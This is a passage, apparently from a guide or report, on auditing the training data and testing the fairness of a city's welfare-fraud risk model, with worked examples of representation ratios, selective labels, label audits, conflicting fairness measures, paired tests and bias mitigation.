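4. Compare the total with a critical value. With two groups, random selection would produce a total above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The city can rule out chance, but the test measures how strong the evidence of a difference is, not how much the difference matters. A file with 3,100 records from group B instead of the expected 3,000 would score 4.8 and fail, although its ratio of 1.03 would hardly matter. A pilot file of 20 records with nine from group B would score 2.1 and pass, although its ratio is also 1.5. The test also assumes independent records, so a claimant who appears five times makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The city reports the ratio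 first and uses the test only to check whether the file is large enough to rely on the ratio.

Both calculations can hide gaps within a group, just as comparing flags by one attribute at a time can. The city therefore counts combinations of attributes, using a table that divides the file by ethnic group and district.

| | Claimants | Share of claimants | Records | Share of file | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
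| Group A, northern district | 5,000 | 5% | 1,100 | 11% | 2.2 |
| Group A, rest of the city | 65,000 | 65% | 4,400 | 44% | 0.68 |
| Group B, northern district | 20,000 | 20% | 4,100 | 41% | 2.05 |
| Group B, rest of the city | 10,000 | 10% | 400 | 4% | 0.4 |

Group B has too many records overall, but its members outside the northern district have the lowest ratio in the table. A model could learn what group B's claims look like in the north and apply those patterns to members elsewhere, who live and work in quite different conditions.

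Intersectional groups can be smaller still. The claimants' advice service is most worried about older women in group B. Suppose there are 3,000 of them and the file has 120 of their records, six of which have a fraud label. Their ratio is 0.4, the same as for group B outside the north, but the six fraud labels are more worrying, because a model that learns what fraud looks like among these women from so few cases will mostly learn the peculiarities of those cases. A group can have plenty of records but almost none with the outcome that the model has to predict, so the city counts the records with and without a fraud label for each combination of characteristics.

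The provider can correct the proportions by weighting, which means that some records count for more than others in training. If each record from group A counts as 1.27 and each from group B as 0.67, the weighted file has the equivalent of 7,000 records from A and 3,000 from B. Weighting adds no new information about anyone, and it reduces precision somewhat. By a standard formula, the weighted file is about as informative as 9,170 equally weighted records. Each record from group B outside the north would need a weight of 2.5 to restore that part of the population to its correct share, so each mistake in those 400 records would count two and a half times.

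### Missing values

A dataset can include a group's records but lack useful information in them. Suppose the field for past employment is blank in 4% of group A's records and 18% of group B's, because the translated form marked it as optional. The overall rate of 10.3% would not attract much attention, so the city calculates the share of missing values separately for each group and each important field.

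Some ways of handling the gaps can make them worse. If the provider deletes every record with a blank, it removes 220 records from group A and 810 from group B. Group B's share of the file then falls from 45% to 41%, and its representation ratio improves from 1.5 to 1.37, although the data about group B are worse. If the provider fills each blank with the most common answer, it will mostly copy group A's employment patterns into group B's records. If it adds a feature that marks missing answers, the model may use that feature as a proxy for having filled in the translated form.

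Comparing distributions does not reliably reveal this problem. Jung and colleagues deleted half the values in each column of the hospital records at random. The completeness score fell by 0.493, but the distribution score fell by only 0.043, which is reasonable because a random half of the values has much the same distribution as the whole. They also tried replacing half the values in each column with other values from the same column. The distribution score fell by 0.142, while a score for whether the columns still agreed with each other fell by 0.887. A file can therefore have nearly the right proportions even when many of its records combine details from different people.

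### Comparing training records with live claims

To find out whether the file matches the conditions of use, the city trains a separate classifier to tell training records from live ones. If the classifier cannot do this better than chance, the two sets look alike in the recorded features. The method resembles the earlier test for proxies:

1. Take equal numbers of training records and recent claims, and label each by its source.
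2. Remove columns that would give the answer away, such as dates, claim numbers and the fraud label.
3. Train the classifier on part of this data and run it on the rest.
4. Measure how well it distinguishes the two, on the same scale as in the proxy test, where 50% means that it found no difference.
5. Find the features on which it relies most, and repeat the test within each group.

The city should expect a high result, because its training records all come from investigations and live claims do not. To separate this effect from changes over time, it runs the test twice. The first run compares investigated claims with other claims from the same years to measure how unusual the investigated claims were, and the result is 74%. The second compares all claims from those years with all claims from the last three months, and the result is 58% in group A and 71% in group B. Form type and employment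 fields account for most of the difference, because the city has since put its translated form online and rewritten the questions.

The training data are therefore more out of date for group B than for group A, even though group B has more than its share of records. UNESCO describes this situation in its question about training and live data. According to a note in ISO/IEC's final draft of 5259-2 (2024), such a mismatch most harms a model that fits its training data too closely. The city asks the provider to train on more recent claims or to leave out the fields that changed.

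A result near 50% would be only partly reassuring. Live claims have no fraud labels yet, so the classifier can compare only the claims' features, not how those features relate to fraud. Frequent changes of address, for example, might once have been a sign of fraud but now be a result of rising rents. Only new investigations can reveal such a change. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 24368 recommends regular monitoring both for this kind of change, which it calls concept drift, and for changes in the features themselves, which it calls distribution drift.

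### Fraud that nobody looked for

The fraud labels are selective, meaning that outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision singled out. The city knows whether investigators found fraud in 10,000 claims, but not how much fraud there was in the other 90,000. A model usually becomes more accurate for a group with more examples, but with selective labels, Group B's high share of the file may not work in its favour.

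Suppose investigators found fraud in 1,100 claims from group A and 900 from group B, which is 20% of the claims they investigated in each group. One provider trains its model only on the investigated claims, where the fraud rate is the same in both groups. Another provider wants more data, so it adds the other 90,000 claims and labels them all "no fraud". Recorded fraud is now 1.6% in group A (1,100 of 70,000) and 3% in group B (900 of 30,000), only because investigators checked a larger share of group B's claims. The model learns, through postcodes and other proxies, to rate group B as nearly twice as risky.

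Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake. If the provider sets aside part of the same file as test data, those records contain the same false zeros, and the model scores well by reproducing them.

The version without the added claims is better, but equal rates of 20% do not prove that the groups commit fraud equally often. Investigators may have opened cases in group B on weaker grounds or relied on different kinds of tip-off. Without further assumptions, the fraud rate in group A could be anywhere from 1.6% (if every uninvestigated claim was honest) to 94% (if none was). For group B, the range is 3% to 88%. The upper figures are implausible, but ruling them out requires knowledge from outside the data.

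Weighting the investigated claims to resemble all claims can help if every kind of claim had some chance of being investigated and if investigators chose claims based on information in the file. The second condition is doubtful when a caseworker acts on a tone of voice or a neighbour's phone call. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) developed another approach for settings such as bail, where a judge's decision determines which outcomes are observed. It relies on more lenient decision-makers, who produce outcomes for a wider range of cases. A city could do the same with investigators who open more cases than their colleagues, but only if claims reach investigators more or less at random.

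Investigating a random sample is the most reliable solution. If the city investigated 1,000 random claims in each group and found fraud in 3% of them, it would know each rate to within about one percentage point. Those 2,000 investigations would be a lot of work for a team that would otherwise examine 3,000 flagged claims, so the city reserves 400 random investigations a year, 200 in each group, and combines the results over several years. Most of the people it picks will be honest. Investigating them is easier to justify because their payments continue in the meantime, though they will still have to find documents and worry about the outcome.

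Without a random sample, the problem can grow, because each version of the model influences the labels used to train the next. Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires providers to examine data for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The city's plan to train later versions on investigation results fits that description, so the city keeps the randomly sampled cases in a separate file and tests each new version on them.

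### Auditing the labels

Even for claims that someone investigated, "fraud" may not mean the same thing in both groups. A label audit checks this by having other people decide a sample of closed cases again:

1. Draw a random sample of cases from each group, with enough fraud and non-fraud labels in each.
2. Remove names, languages and anything else that reveals the group, as well as the original decision.
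3. Have two experienced reviewers decide each case separately, using a written definition of fraud that excludes honest mistakes.
4. Settle their disagreements, and record how often they disagreed.
5. Compare the new decisions with the old labels, separately for each group.

ETSI measures label quality as the share of labels that match an expert-validated standard. Suppose the city's reviewers examine 200 cases labelled as fraud in each group. They confirm 184 in group A, or 92%, and 150 in group B, or 75%. In most of the other 50 group B cases, the claimant had misunderstood a question on the form. The overall accuracy of 83.5% would hide this difference, so the city reports the groups separately.

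If the sample is typical, about 1,010 of the 1,100 fraud labels in group A are correct, and 675 of the 900 in group B. The share of investigations that found real fraud, which had been equal in the two groups, falls to about 18% in group A and 15% in group B. Investigations in group B were therefore more likely to involve honest people. The city also has to check cases labelled "no fraud", since investigators may have missed fraud or accepted excuses more readily in one group.

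If the audit's reviewers learned their work in the same office as the investigators, they may share the same assumptions and confirm each other's mistakes. The city therefore includes a reviewer from outside the fraud team and asks the advice service to comment on the written definition. Some files will contain too little information to judge, and reviewers should be allowed to say so, because forcing a decision would make the labels look more certain than they are.

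### Does representative data lead to equal treatment?

Much public discussion of AI bias assumes that more representative training data will reduce discrimination. UNESCO cites research in which facial analysis systems misclassified people with darker skin, particularly women, more often than others. It names a lack of diversity in datasets as a frequent cause of discriminatory outcomes. The argument is convincing for these systems because the correct classification of a photograph does not depend on a person's earlier decision. Adding photographs of the people whom a system misclassifies should therefore improve it.

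The argument is weaker when the label reflects unequal treatment. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that helped a large US hospital choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

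More records of Black patients would only have made the software better at predicting their lower costs. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label from costs to an index that combined costs and health, the measured bias fell by 84%. The original data were unrepresentative if representativeness requires labels to mean the same thing for everyone, because a dollar of cost stood for more illness in Black patients than in white patients. Most suppliers don't check for this when they compare a dataset with the census.

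Even if the labels are sound, the right proportion of each group in the training data depends on the aim. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled how accuracy for a group changes with the composition of the training data. In their model, a group's error falls as records are added, down to a level that more data cannot improve. The model has separate terms for the number of records from that group and the number in the whole dataset. They fitted it to image, text and tabular data.

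To see the consequences for the city in a simplified version, suppose that the file has 10,000 records, that the error in each group is 10 divided by the square root of its number of records, and that one group's records do not reduce the other's error.

| Group B's share of the file | Error in group A | Error in group B | Average over all claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the population | 12.0% | 18.3% | 13.8% |
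| 36% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 13.75% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The file that mirrors the population has the largest gap in accuracy between the groups. It also doesn't have the highest average accuracy, which peaks when group B makes up about 36% of the file, because an extra record improves accuracy more for a group with few records. Equal numbers remove the gap but lower average accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. These figures depend on the assumptions. If group B's claims were more varied, it would need more than half the records to match group A's accuracy. If the groups were very alike, each group's share of the records would hardly matter.

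The calculation also shows why group B's 45% share should not reassure the city. It predicts nearly equal errors in the two groups at that share, but it defines an error as a disagreement with the label, and a quarter of group B's fraud labels are wrong. A model could reproduce those labels perfectly, and so count as accurate, while accusing people of fraud when they had misread a form.

Recent research provides little evidence on how much a better dataset improves equality in practice. Jung and colleagues found that adding errors lowered both data quality scores and a model's performance, but this finding concerns overall performance, not differences between groups. Of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, only 16.2% assess the data or other inputs, while 87.5% of the fairness measures assess the model or its output. Researchers therefore have far more ways to detect unequal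 results than to trace them to the records behind them. The city needs both the finished model's error rates and the checks on its data, because either can look acceptable when the other does not.

### Documenting the data

The results of these checks belong in a document that stays with the dataset, because the people who know why a field is blank will eventually leave. Gebru and colleagues proposed such a document in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It covers the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, suitable uses and maintainer. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* extends this work into a data card designed with the AI Act in mind, on the grounds that it is often unclear what Article 10(3) means in practice.

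For the city's file, the most useful entries are the ones that a summary of averages would leave out:

- the reference population, and the date of its figures
- how caseworkers chose claims for investigation, and how this changed over the years
- the number of records and of each label, by group and for combinations of attributes
- the share of missing values in each group, and what the provider did about them
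- the definition of fraud that investigators used, with the results of the label audit
- changes to forms, benefit rules or computer systems during the period
- the claimants for whom the data are too thin to support a prediction

The last entry answers a question in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text. Under "human control of technology", the text calls for documentation of the contexts and people for which the system is, and is not, expected to work best, given the dataset's composition. The city would list group B outside the northern district and older women in group B. It could then leave claims from these people out of the scoring and choose a few at random for investigation. Those investigations would also produce the records the city lacks.

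Documentation is harder to obtain when the provider owns the data. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, recommend examining training data for over- and under-represented examples but note that such data are often proprietary. They suggest guidelines for anonymising datasets so that people can still detect gaps. For example, a bidder that trained its model on another city's claims could provide counts by group, label and year without releasing individual records. Small counts can identify people, so the bidder might have to merge some categories, often the ones the city most needs to see. In that case, an independent tester could examine the full file under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether each group meets a minimum number the city set in advance.

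The provider also has to keep the document up to date. Part 5 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, published in 2025, is meant to help an organisation's governing body oversee data quality throughout the life of the data. Parts 3 and 4 cover management requirements and processes. Under the city's contract, the provider must send a new version of the document, with the changes marked, whenever it retrains the model. The city repeats the comparison with live claims before it accepts the update.

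## Testing a model for discrimination

Even a model trained on good data can treat groups differently, so UNESCO also asks how the finished model behaves. The team states whether it has tested the algorithm with different groups, whether accuracy or another performance measure differed between them, and whether any group suffered a discriminatory effect. It also states which technical notion of fairness the system is meant to satisfy, such as individual fairness, demographic parity or equal opportunity. This choice matters because a model can meet one definition of fairness while failing another. UNESCO puts the question under accessibility, where someone looking for test results could easily miss it, and refers readers elsewhere for definitions.

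### The measures and the claims behind them

Suppose the city tests a bidder's model on a random sample of 10,000 claims that reviewers have fully checked. To keep the arithmetic simple, the sample is 25 times the number of random investigations in a year, and both violations and flags are more common in it than the city would expect. A violation is a deliberate breach of the benefit rules, and claimants without one count as honest.

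Group A has 7,000 people in the sample, 700 of whom have violations. The model flags 420 of those 700 and 630 of the people without violations. Group B has 3,000 people, 600 of whom have violations. The model flags 360 of those 600 and 240 of the people without violations.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged people / everyone | 1,050 / 7,000 = 15% | 600 / 3,000 = 20% |
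| True positive rate (TPR) | flagged violators / all violators | 420 / 700 = 60% | 360 / 600 = 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged honest people / all honest people | 630 / 6,300 = 10% | 240 / 2,400 = 10% |
| Precision | flagged violators / flagged people | 420 / 1,050 = 40% | 360 / 600 = 60% |
| Accuracy | correct results / everyone | 6,090 / 7,000 = 87% | 2,520 / 3,000 = 84% |

Accuracy is the only measure named in UNESCO's question, but it is the least useful one here. The model classifies 86.1% of all claimants correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 87% correctly. Accuracy gives equal weight to missed violations and wrongful flags, and it depends mostly on results for the honest majority. It is also lower in group B, even though the model has the same error rates in both groups. This is because the model misses 40% of violators but wrongly flags only 10% of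 honest people, and violators make up a larger share of group B.

Each of the other measures can serve as a definition of fairness, and each rests on a different moral claim. Several of the definitions below follow *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017).

- *Demographic parity* means equal selection rates. The claim is that the burden of investigation should fall evenly on the groups. It is most persuasive when people have reason to distrust the records of who broke the rules.
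- *Equal opportunity* means equal true positive rates. If a flag brings something good, such as extra medical care, the claim is that people with the same need should have the same chance of getting help. For a fraud model, it means that violators in one group should not escape more often than those in the other.
- *Predictive equality* means equal false positive rates, so that honest people run the same risk of a wrongful accusation whatever their group. *Equalised odds* requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.
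- *Predictive parity* means equal precision. The claim is that a flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone who receives one.
- *Calibration* concerns the score before the city applies a threshold. Among people with a score of *s*, the share with a violation must be the same in both groups: P(violation | score = *s*, A) = P(violation | score = *s*, B). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version, in which the share must also equal the score. They argue that without calibration, officials have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.
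- *Individual fairness* means that similar people receive similar predictions, an idea that Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, traces to Dwork and colleagues in 2012. In its usual form, the difference between two people's scores must not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between them: |score(*x*) − score(*y*)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *y*).

Tests of individual fairness don't compare groups, but someone has to define how similar two people are. If the city counts two claimants as similar when their recorded incomes match, it is relying on tax office data that is two months behind.

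By these definitions, the bidder's model satisfies equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalised odds, but not demographic parity or predictive parity. A claimant in group B can correctly object that the model flags people in that group a third more often than people in group A, and a claimant in group A that most flags in that group are wrong.

### What ISO/IEC's bias documents add

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), or TR 24027, gives formulas for equalised odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. It gives none for predictive parity or calibration, although both matter to a caseworker acting on a flag or a score. It does recommend calculating precision and the true positive rate separately for demographic groups, because good overall figures can hide poor results for one group. Clause 7, which presents the formulas, does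 not mention that they can conflict.

The most useful idea in ISO/IEC TR 24027 is "delta", the largest difference between groups that the organisation will accept. The organisation can set delta before testing, when it also chooses the groups and justifies its choice of measures. The system counts as sufficiently fair if the differences stay within a sufficiently small delta. TR 24027 gives no value for delta, so a provider could set it at 20 percentage points and still follow the text.

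ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, turns some of this advice into requirements. ISO/IEC published it in October 2024, and the details here come from the final draft of June that year. An organisation that follows it must:

- set its tolerances before it evaluates the system, and justify them in the documentation
- state any criteria for the system's output as numbers
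- document why it chose its measures
- test on data that it did not use for training
- tell the relevant stakeholders if the system is less correct for some groups, and explain why
- record which stakeholders took part in the decisions, and have them indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates.

The draft requires tests of the whole system as well as the model, because data preparation and the screens that staff use can also introduce bias. It also suggests using several measures, partly to prevent gaming. But like TR 24027, it sets no margin of its own. If the city's tender requires bidders to follow TS 12791, the city will receive reasons and test results to examine, but no guarantee of a particular level of equality.

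*Standardised bias?* points out that Europe has adopted ISO/IEC's bias documents as technical recommendations or specifications, not as standards. Following them therefore does not bring the presumption of compliance that the AI Act attaches to harmonised standards. A standard written for the Act is still in draft. The German standards institute, DIN, lists an English version dated November 2026, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). According to the abstract, it covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want, as set out in their own specification of the system. It might well omit biases that matter to the people the system assesses.

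### The four-fifths rule

The best-known margin is the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. As Narla explains, a ratio below four-fifths for a protected group in an employer's selections counts as evidence of adverse impact. Such a gap is a reason to look more closely, since the employer may still be able to justify it.

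The city can apply the rule to the counts from its test in two ways. The ratio of the flag rates is 15% / 20% = 0.75, which fails. The ratio of the rates at which the groups are *not* flagged is 80% / 85% = 0.94, which passes.

The second calculation is almost useless for a fraud model, although it is closer to the rule's original use in recruitment, where selection is the outcome people want. If a model flags no more than 20% of any group, at least 80% of every group is not flagged, so the ratio cannot fall below 0.8. If a model flagged 3,000 of the city's 100,000 claimants, all of them in group B, it would flag 10% of group B and nobody in group A, but it would still pass with a ratio of 0.9. An impact ratio is therefore of little use to the city unless the bidder states which outcome it used.

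Narla avoids this confusion by fixing in advance which group's rate is divided by which, then interpreting the ratio according to the outcome the model predicts. The warning sign is a ratio below 0.8 for minority applicants if the model predicts who will pass the bar exam, but a ratio above 1 if it predicts who will default on a loan. The city also fixes the order, dividing group B's flag rate by group A's to get 1.33.

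Another common convention accepts any difference in selection rates below 0.1, or ten percentage points. The bidder's model has a difference of five points and passes easily, although its ratio of flag rates fails the four-fifths rule. The extreme model that flags only group B would have a difference of exactly ten points. A fixed limit on the difference is far too lenient for outcomes as rare as fraud flags.

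None of these thresholds takes account of whether the flags are correct. A city that chose people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 and would send most of its investigators to honest people. The 80% rule is still used in AI testing largely because there are few alternatives. Of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, only 26.9% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with a discussion of suitable thresholds. Practitioners fall back on judgement or on heuristics such as the 80% rule, even in fields it was not written for. US credit law, for example, does not adopt it.

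### Why the measures conflict

In most cases, no provider can supply a model that satisfies all the definitions, however good the data or the programmers, because the base rate differs between groups. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group with a violation. It is 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

Chouldechova uses an equation that links the base rate to the error rates and precision. It takes three steps to derive:

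1. Flagged violators make up *p* × TPR of a group, and flagged honest people make up (1 − *p*) × FPR.
2. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so the number of wrong flags divided by the number of right flags is (1 − precision) / precision.
3. Dividing the second quantity in step 1 by the first gives the same ratio. Solving for the false positive rate gives FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

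The false positive rate for group A is 0.1/0.9 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.6 = 10%. For group B, it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10%. The first factor is more than twice as large for group B, so the false positive rates are equal only because the precision differs.

Now suppose the city requires equal precision and the provider delivers a model with 50% precision and a 60% true positive rate in both groups. The equation then fixes the false positive rates at 6.7% in group A and 15% in group B. An honest person in group B would be more than twice as likely to be investigated as an honest one in group A.

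Chouldechova's general result is that if base rates differ between groups and precision is equal, the false positive rates and the true positive rates cannot both be equal across groups. The only exception of practical interest is a model that never flags an honest person and so has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

The result explained a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the figures. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white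 defendants, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, violators have the same average score in both groups, and honest people have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

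If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of violators and *y* the average score of honest people. Then *p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, which rearranges to *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). With base rates of 10% and 20%, *y* is one-ninth of (1 − *x*) in one group and one-quarter of it in the other. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both can hold only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which is perfect prediction. The result does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to caseworkers who estimate risk by hand.

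The theorem about averages can reveal an inequality that error rates at a single threshold don't show. Suppose every flagged claim in the city's test has a score of either 30% or 70%, and the scores are calibrated. If three-quarters of group A's flags have the lower score and three-quarters of group B's have the higher one, precision is 40% for group A and 60% for group B, as in the test. The false positive rates are still equal. But 56% of the honest people flagged in group B have the higher score, compared with 12.5% in group A. If investigators start with the highest scores and run out of time, most of the honest people they investigate will come from group B.

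Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the share of violators in the group. If both error rates are equal across groups, the model flags a larger share of the group with the higher *p*, unless its true and false positive rates are the same. In that case, it flags violators no more often than honest people, so it is worthless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this conflict, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that, when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible.

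### How to choose

The theorems do not determine which definition to give up. One common answer is to choose based on the harm at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. In a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most, so that the test misses the same share of cases in each group. In a decision to detain someone, a false positive means detaining a person who would not have offended, so false positive rates should be equal. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated.

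The worst harm on the city's list is six weeks without payments for an honest claimant, which is a reason to test for equal false positive rates. Chouldechova shows that if flagged people receive a longer penalty than everyone else, the difference in average penalty between honest people in the two groups is the extra length of the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If every flag led to a six-week suspension, honest people under the equal-precision model would lose an average of 0.4 weeks of payments in group A and 0.9 weeks in group B.

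Equal false positive rates would remove this difference only if flagged people in both groups were then treated the same. In the city's past files, caseworkers suspended payments twice as often in investigations of group B as in those of group A. If the same ratio holds for honest people, the bidder's model would still lead to suspended payments for twice the share of honest people in group B, even though its false positive rate is 10% in both groups.

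An organisation that chooses the measure by harm may prefer the one its system already passes. The requirement in TS 12791 to justify the criteria in advance helps prevent this, and so does publishing every measure along with the chosen one. Before it opens the bids, the city agrees with the claimants' advice service that the higher of the two false positive rates may be at most 1.2 times the lower, a limit based on judgement rather than a formula. Bidders must also report true positive rates, precision, flag rates and the counts behind them. Many will have to calculate these separately, because very few of the eight automated model-building tools Narayanan examined had dashboards with group fairness measures.

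Another answer is to accept approximate equality. This works well when base rates are close. If 10% of group A and 11% of group B had violations, a model with 40% precision and a 60% true positive rate in both groups would have false positive rates of 10% and 11.1%, within the city's margin. With base rates of 10% and 20%, the same precision and true positive rate would give false positive rates of 10% and 22.5%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, a risk score can approximately satisfy their three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Accepting approximate equality therefore helps less as the gap in base rates grows, and people are usually most worried about discrimination when that gap is large.

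Critics can also question the base rates. As *Unravelling the (In)compatibility* notes, there may be no data on the true outcomes. COMPAS's developers and critics argued over recorded reoffending, which depends partly on whom the police watch. In the city's case, labelling every uninvestigated claim "no fraud" would be enough to produce unequal base rates, and the conflict the theorems describe would then result from how claims were recorded.

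Bad labels can also make an unfair model look fair. Suppose 8% of the test's fraud labels in group A and 25% in group B were wrong, as in the city's old files, and that within each group this share was the same whether or not the model had flagged the person. After correction, the false positive rate would be 10.4% in group A and 12.9% in group B, so a model whose rates had seemed equal would fail the city's margin.

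Checking every case in a random sample is the best protection, but even an accurately measured difference in base rates has underlying causes. If people in group B break the reporting rules more often because their work is irregular and the rules demand a new form for every change in hours, the city could simplify the rules. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility* recommends addressing these causes, since equal base rates would remove the conflict. This is good advice for a government, but it won't help an official who has to choose a supplier within a month.

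### Paired tests

A paired test runs two versions of the same case that differ only in a protected attribute, and compares the results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to labour-market experiments in which researchers sent employers matched, fictitious applications and counted the replies. The best known, by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, gave some applicants distinctively white-sounding names and others distinctively Black-sounding ones. Since everything relevant to the job was the same, a difference in replies was evidence that the name caused it. To test software, researchers submit the matched cases to the algorithm instead of to employers.

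The city could test the product that reads caseworkers' notes as follows:

1. Take 2,000 real claims and remove anything else in the notes that refers to ethnic origin.
2. Make two copies of each claim, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B.
3. Run both copies through the model, in random order and with the same settings.
4. Count the pairs in which only one copy gets a flag.

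Suppose the model flags only the group B copy in 50 pairs and only the group A copy in 20, and treats the copies alike in the other 1,930. The group B name then raises the flag rate by 1.5 percentage points, and the city knows the name is responsible because nothing else differs between the copies. Comparing flag rates between real groups cannot show this, because real claimants differ in many ways at once. A paired test also needs no information on who broke the rules, so the city can run it before investigating anyone.

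*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same idea to individual decisions. It looks for decisions that would flip if the attribute changed, so that reviewers can start with those rather than recheck everyone in a disadvantaged group. It also reports group measures, and one model it tested on COMPAS data had an impact ratio of only 0.645 between racial groups.

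Paired tests miss a lot of discrimination. For example, the model that treated the northern district as riskier flags group B about twice as often as group A, but it does not use names or ethnic origin, so changing them would not alter any flags. The city could also change the postcode, but it would then be testing the effect of living in the north. It would also have to decide which other differences between the groups to change, and if it changed all of them, it would be comparing two different claimants.

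A name may also suggest a person's age, religion or social class, so a difference that the test attributes to ethnic origin may be due to one of these instead. The test doesn't check whether either result is correct, so a model that wrongly flags both copies passes. It also covers only the stage that the tester can reach. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of seven stages of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency, where candidates' results depended on how the software, staff decisions, data quality and the order of the stages interacted. A paired test of the software alone could not have found these interactions. The agency also lacked key information about how its supplier's software matched people to jobs.

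For these reasons, the city uses paired tests to check whether a model uses an attribute directly, and group measures to check whether its effects differ between groups. A good result on one does not remove the need for a good result on the other.

### What mitigation costs

TR 24027 sorts the methods for reducing unwanted bias into three types. Developers can change the training data, for example by giving some records more weight; change the training process, for example by penalizing differences between groups; or adjust the finished model's decisions, usually with a separate threshold for each group. The first two require access to the training process, which a buyer seldom has, so a city with an unsatisfactory product will probably be offered the third.

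Suppose the city wants equal flag rates and can still investigate only 1,650 claims from the sample. It lowers the threshold for group A and raises it for group B until the model flags 16.5% of each. Plausible results would be:

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A flagged | 15% | 16.5% |
| Share of group B flagged | 20% | 16.5% |
| Violators flagged, both groups | 780 | 759 |
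| Honest people flagged in group A | 630 | 714 |
| Honest people flagged in group B | 240 | 177 |
| False positive rate, group A | 10% | 11.3% |
| False positive rate, group B | 10% | 7.4% |

The city catches 21 fewer violators. It investigates 63 fewer honest people in group B but 84 more in group A, and the false positive rates now differ by more than the city's own margin allows. One could defend the change if group B had carried most of the burden of investigations for years. But the additional people investigated in group A did not cause that burden, and a threshold that depends on a person's ethnic origin may itself be unlawful direct discrimination.

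The loss of accuracy from making a model fairer varies widely. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) found, also with data from Broward County, that the loss from fairness constraints in decisions to release defendants before trial "can be large in practice". Where a model has learned a faulty pattern, such as flagging everyone in the northern district, correcting it may not reduce accuracy and could even find more fraud.

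Narla tested whether separate thresholds work as intended by applying one widely used tool to models in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool reduced the difference in 9 of 14 cases. Where they had differed by less than five points, it increased the difference in three of four cases. The failures among the 14 cases disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not been trained on. The study is small and covers only one tool, and four cases are too few for a firm rule, but the results are a good reason to test every correction on new data and not to apply one to a model whose selection rates are already nearly equal.

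Narla also found that identical runs of the tool gave different results. The tool decides some cases at random to hit its targets exactly, and these random choices changed with each run until he held them constant. Two claimants in the same group with identical records could therefore get different results. That may be acceptable in a lottery for checks, which the city can explain openly. It is harder to defend in a system meant to pick out suspicious claims, and it conflicts with individual fairness.

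A group measure can also improve because another group is treated worse. A provider could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging more people in the better-off group, but this would increase the number of people harmed. TR 24027 mentions an alternative, minimax fairness, which measures a model by its error in the group where it does worst. Harming the better-off group does not improve this measure. The city therefore asks for each group's rates before and after any correction, as well as the difference between the groups.

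The city would do better to start with changes that need no separate thresholds. The provider could correct the labels, collect more recent records or replace the postcode with a more relevant input. It could also train many versions of the model and offer the one that wrongly flags the fewest people in the worse-off group while finding nearly as much fraud. The draft of TS 12791 includes this selection technique. If a difference remains, the city can reduce its effect by continuing payments during investigations, which protects honest claimants in both groups.

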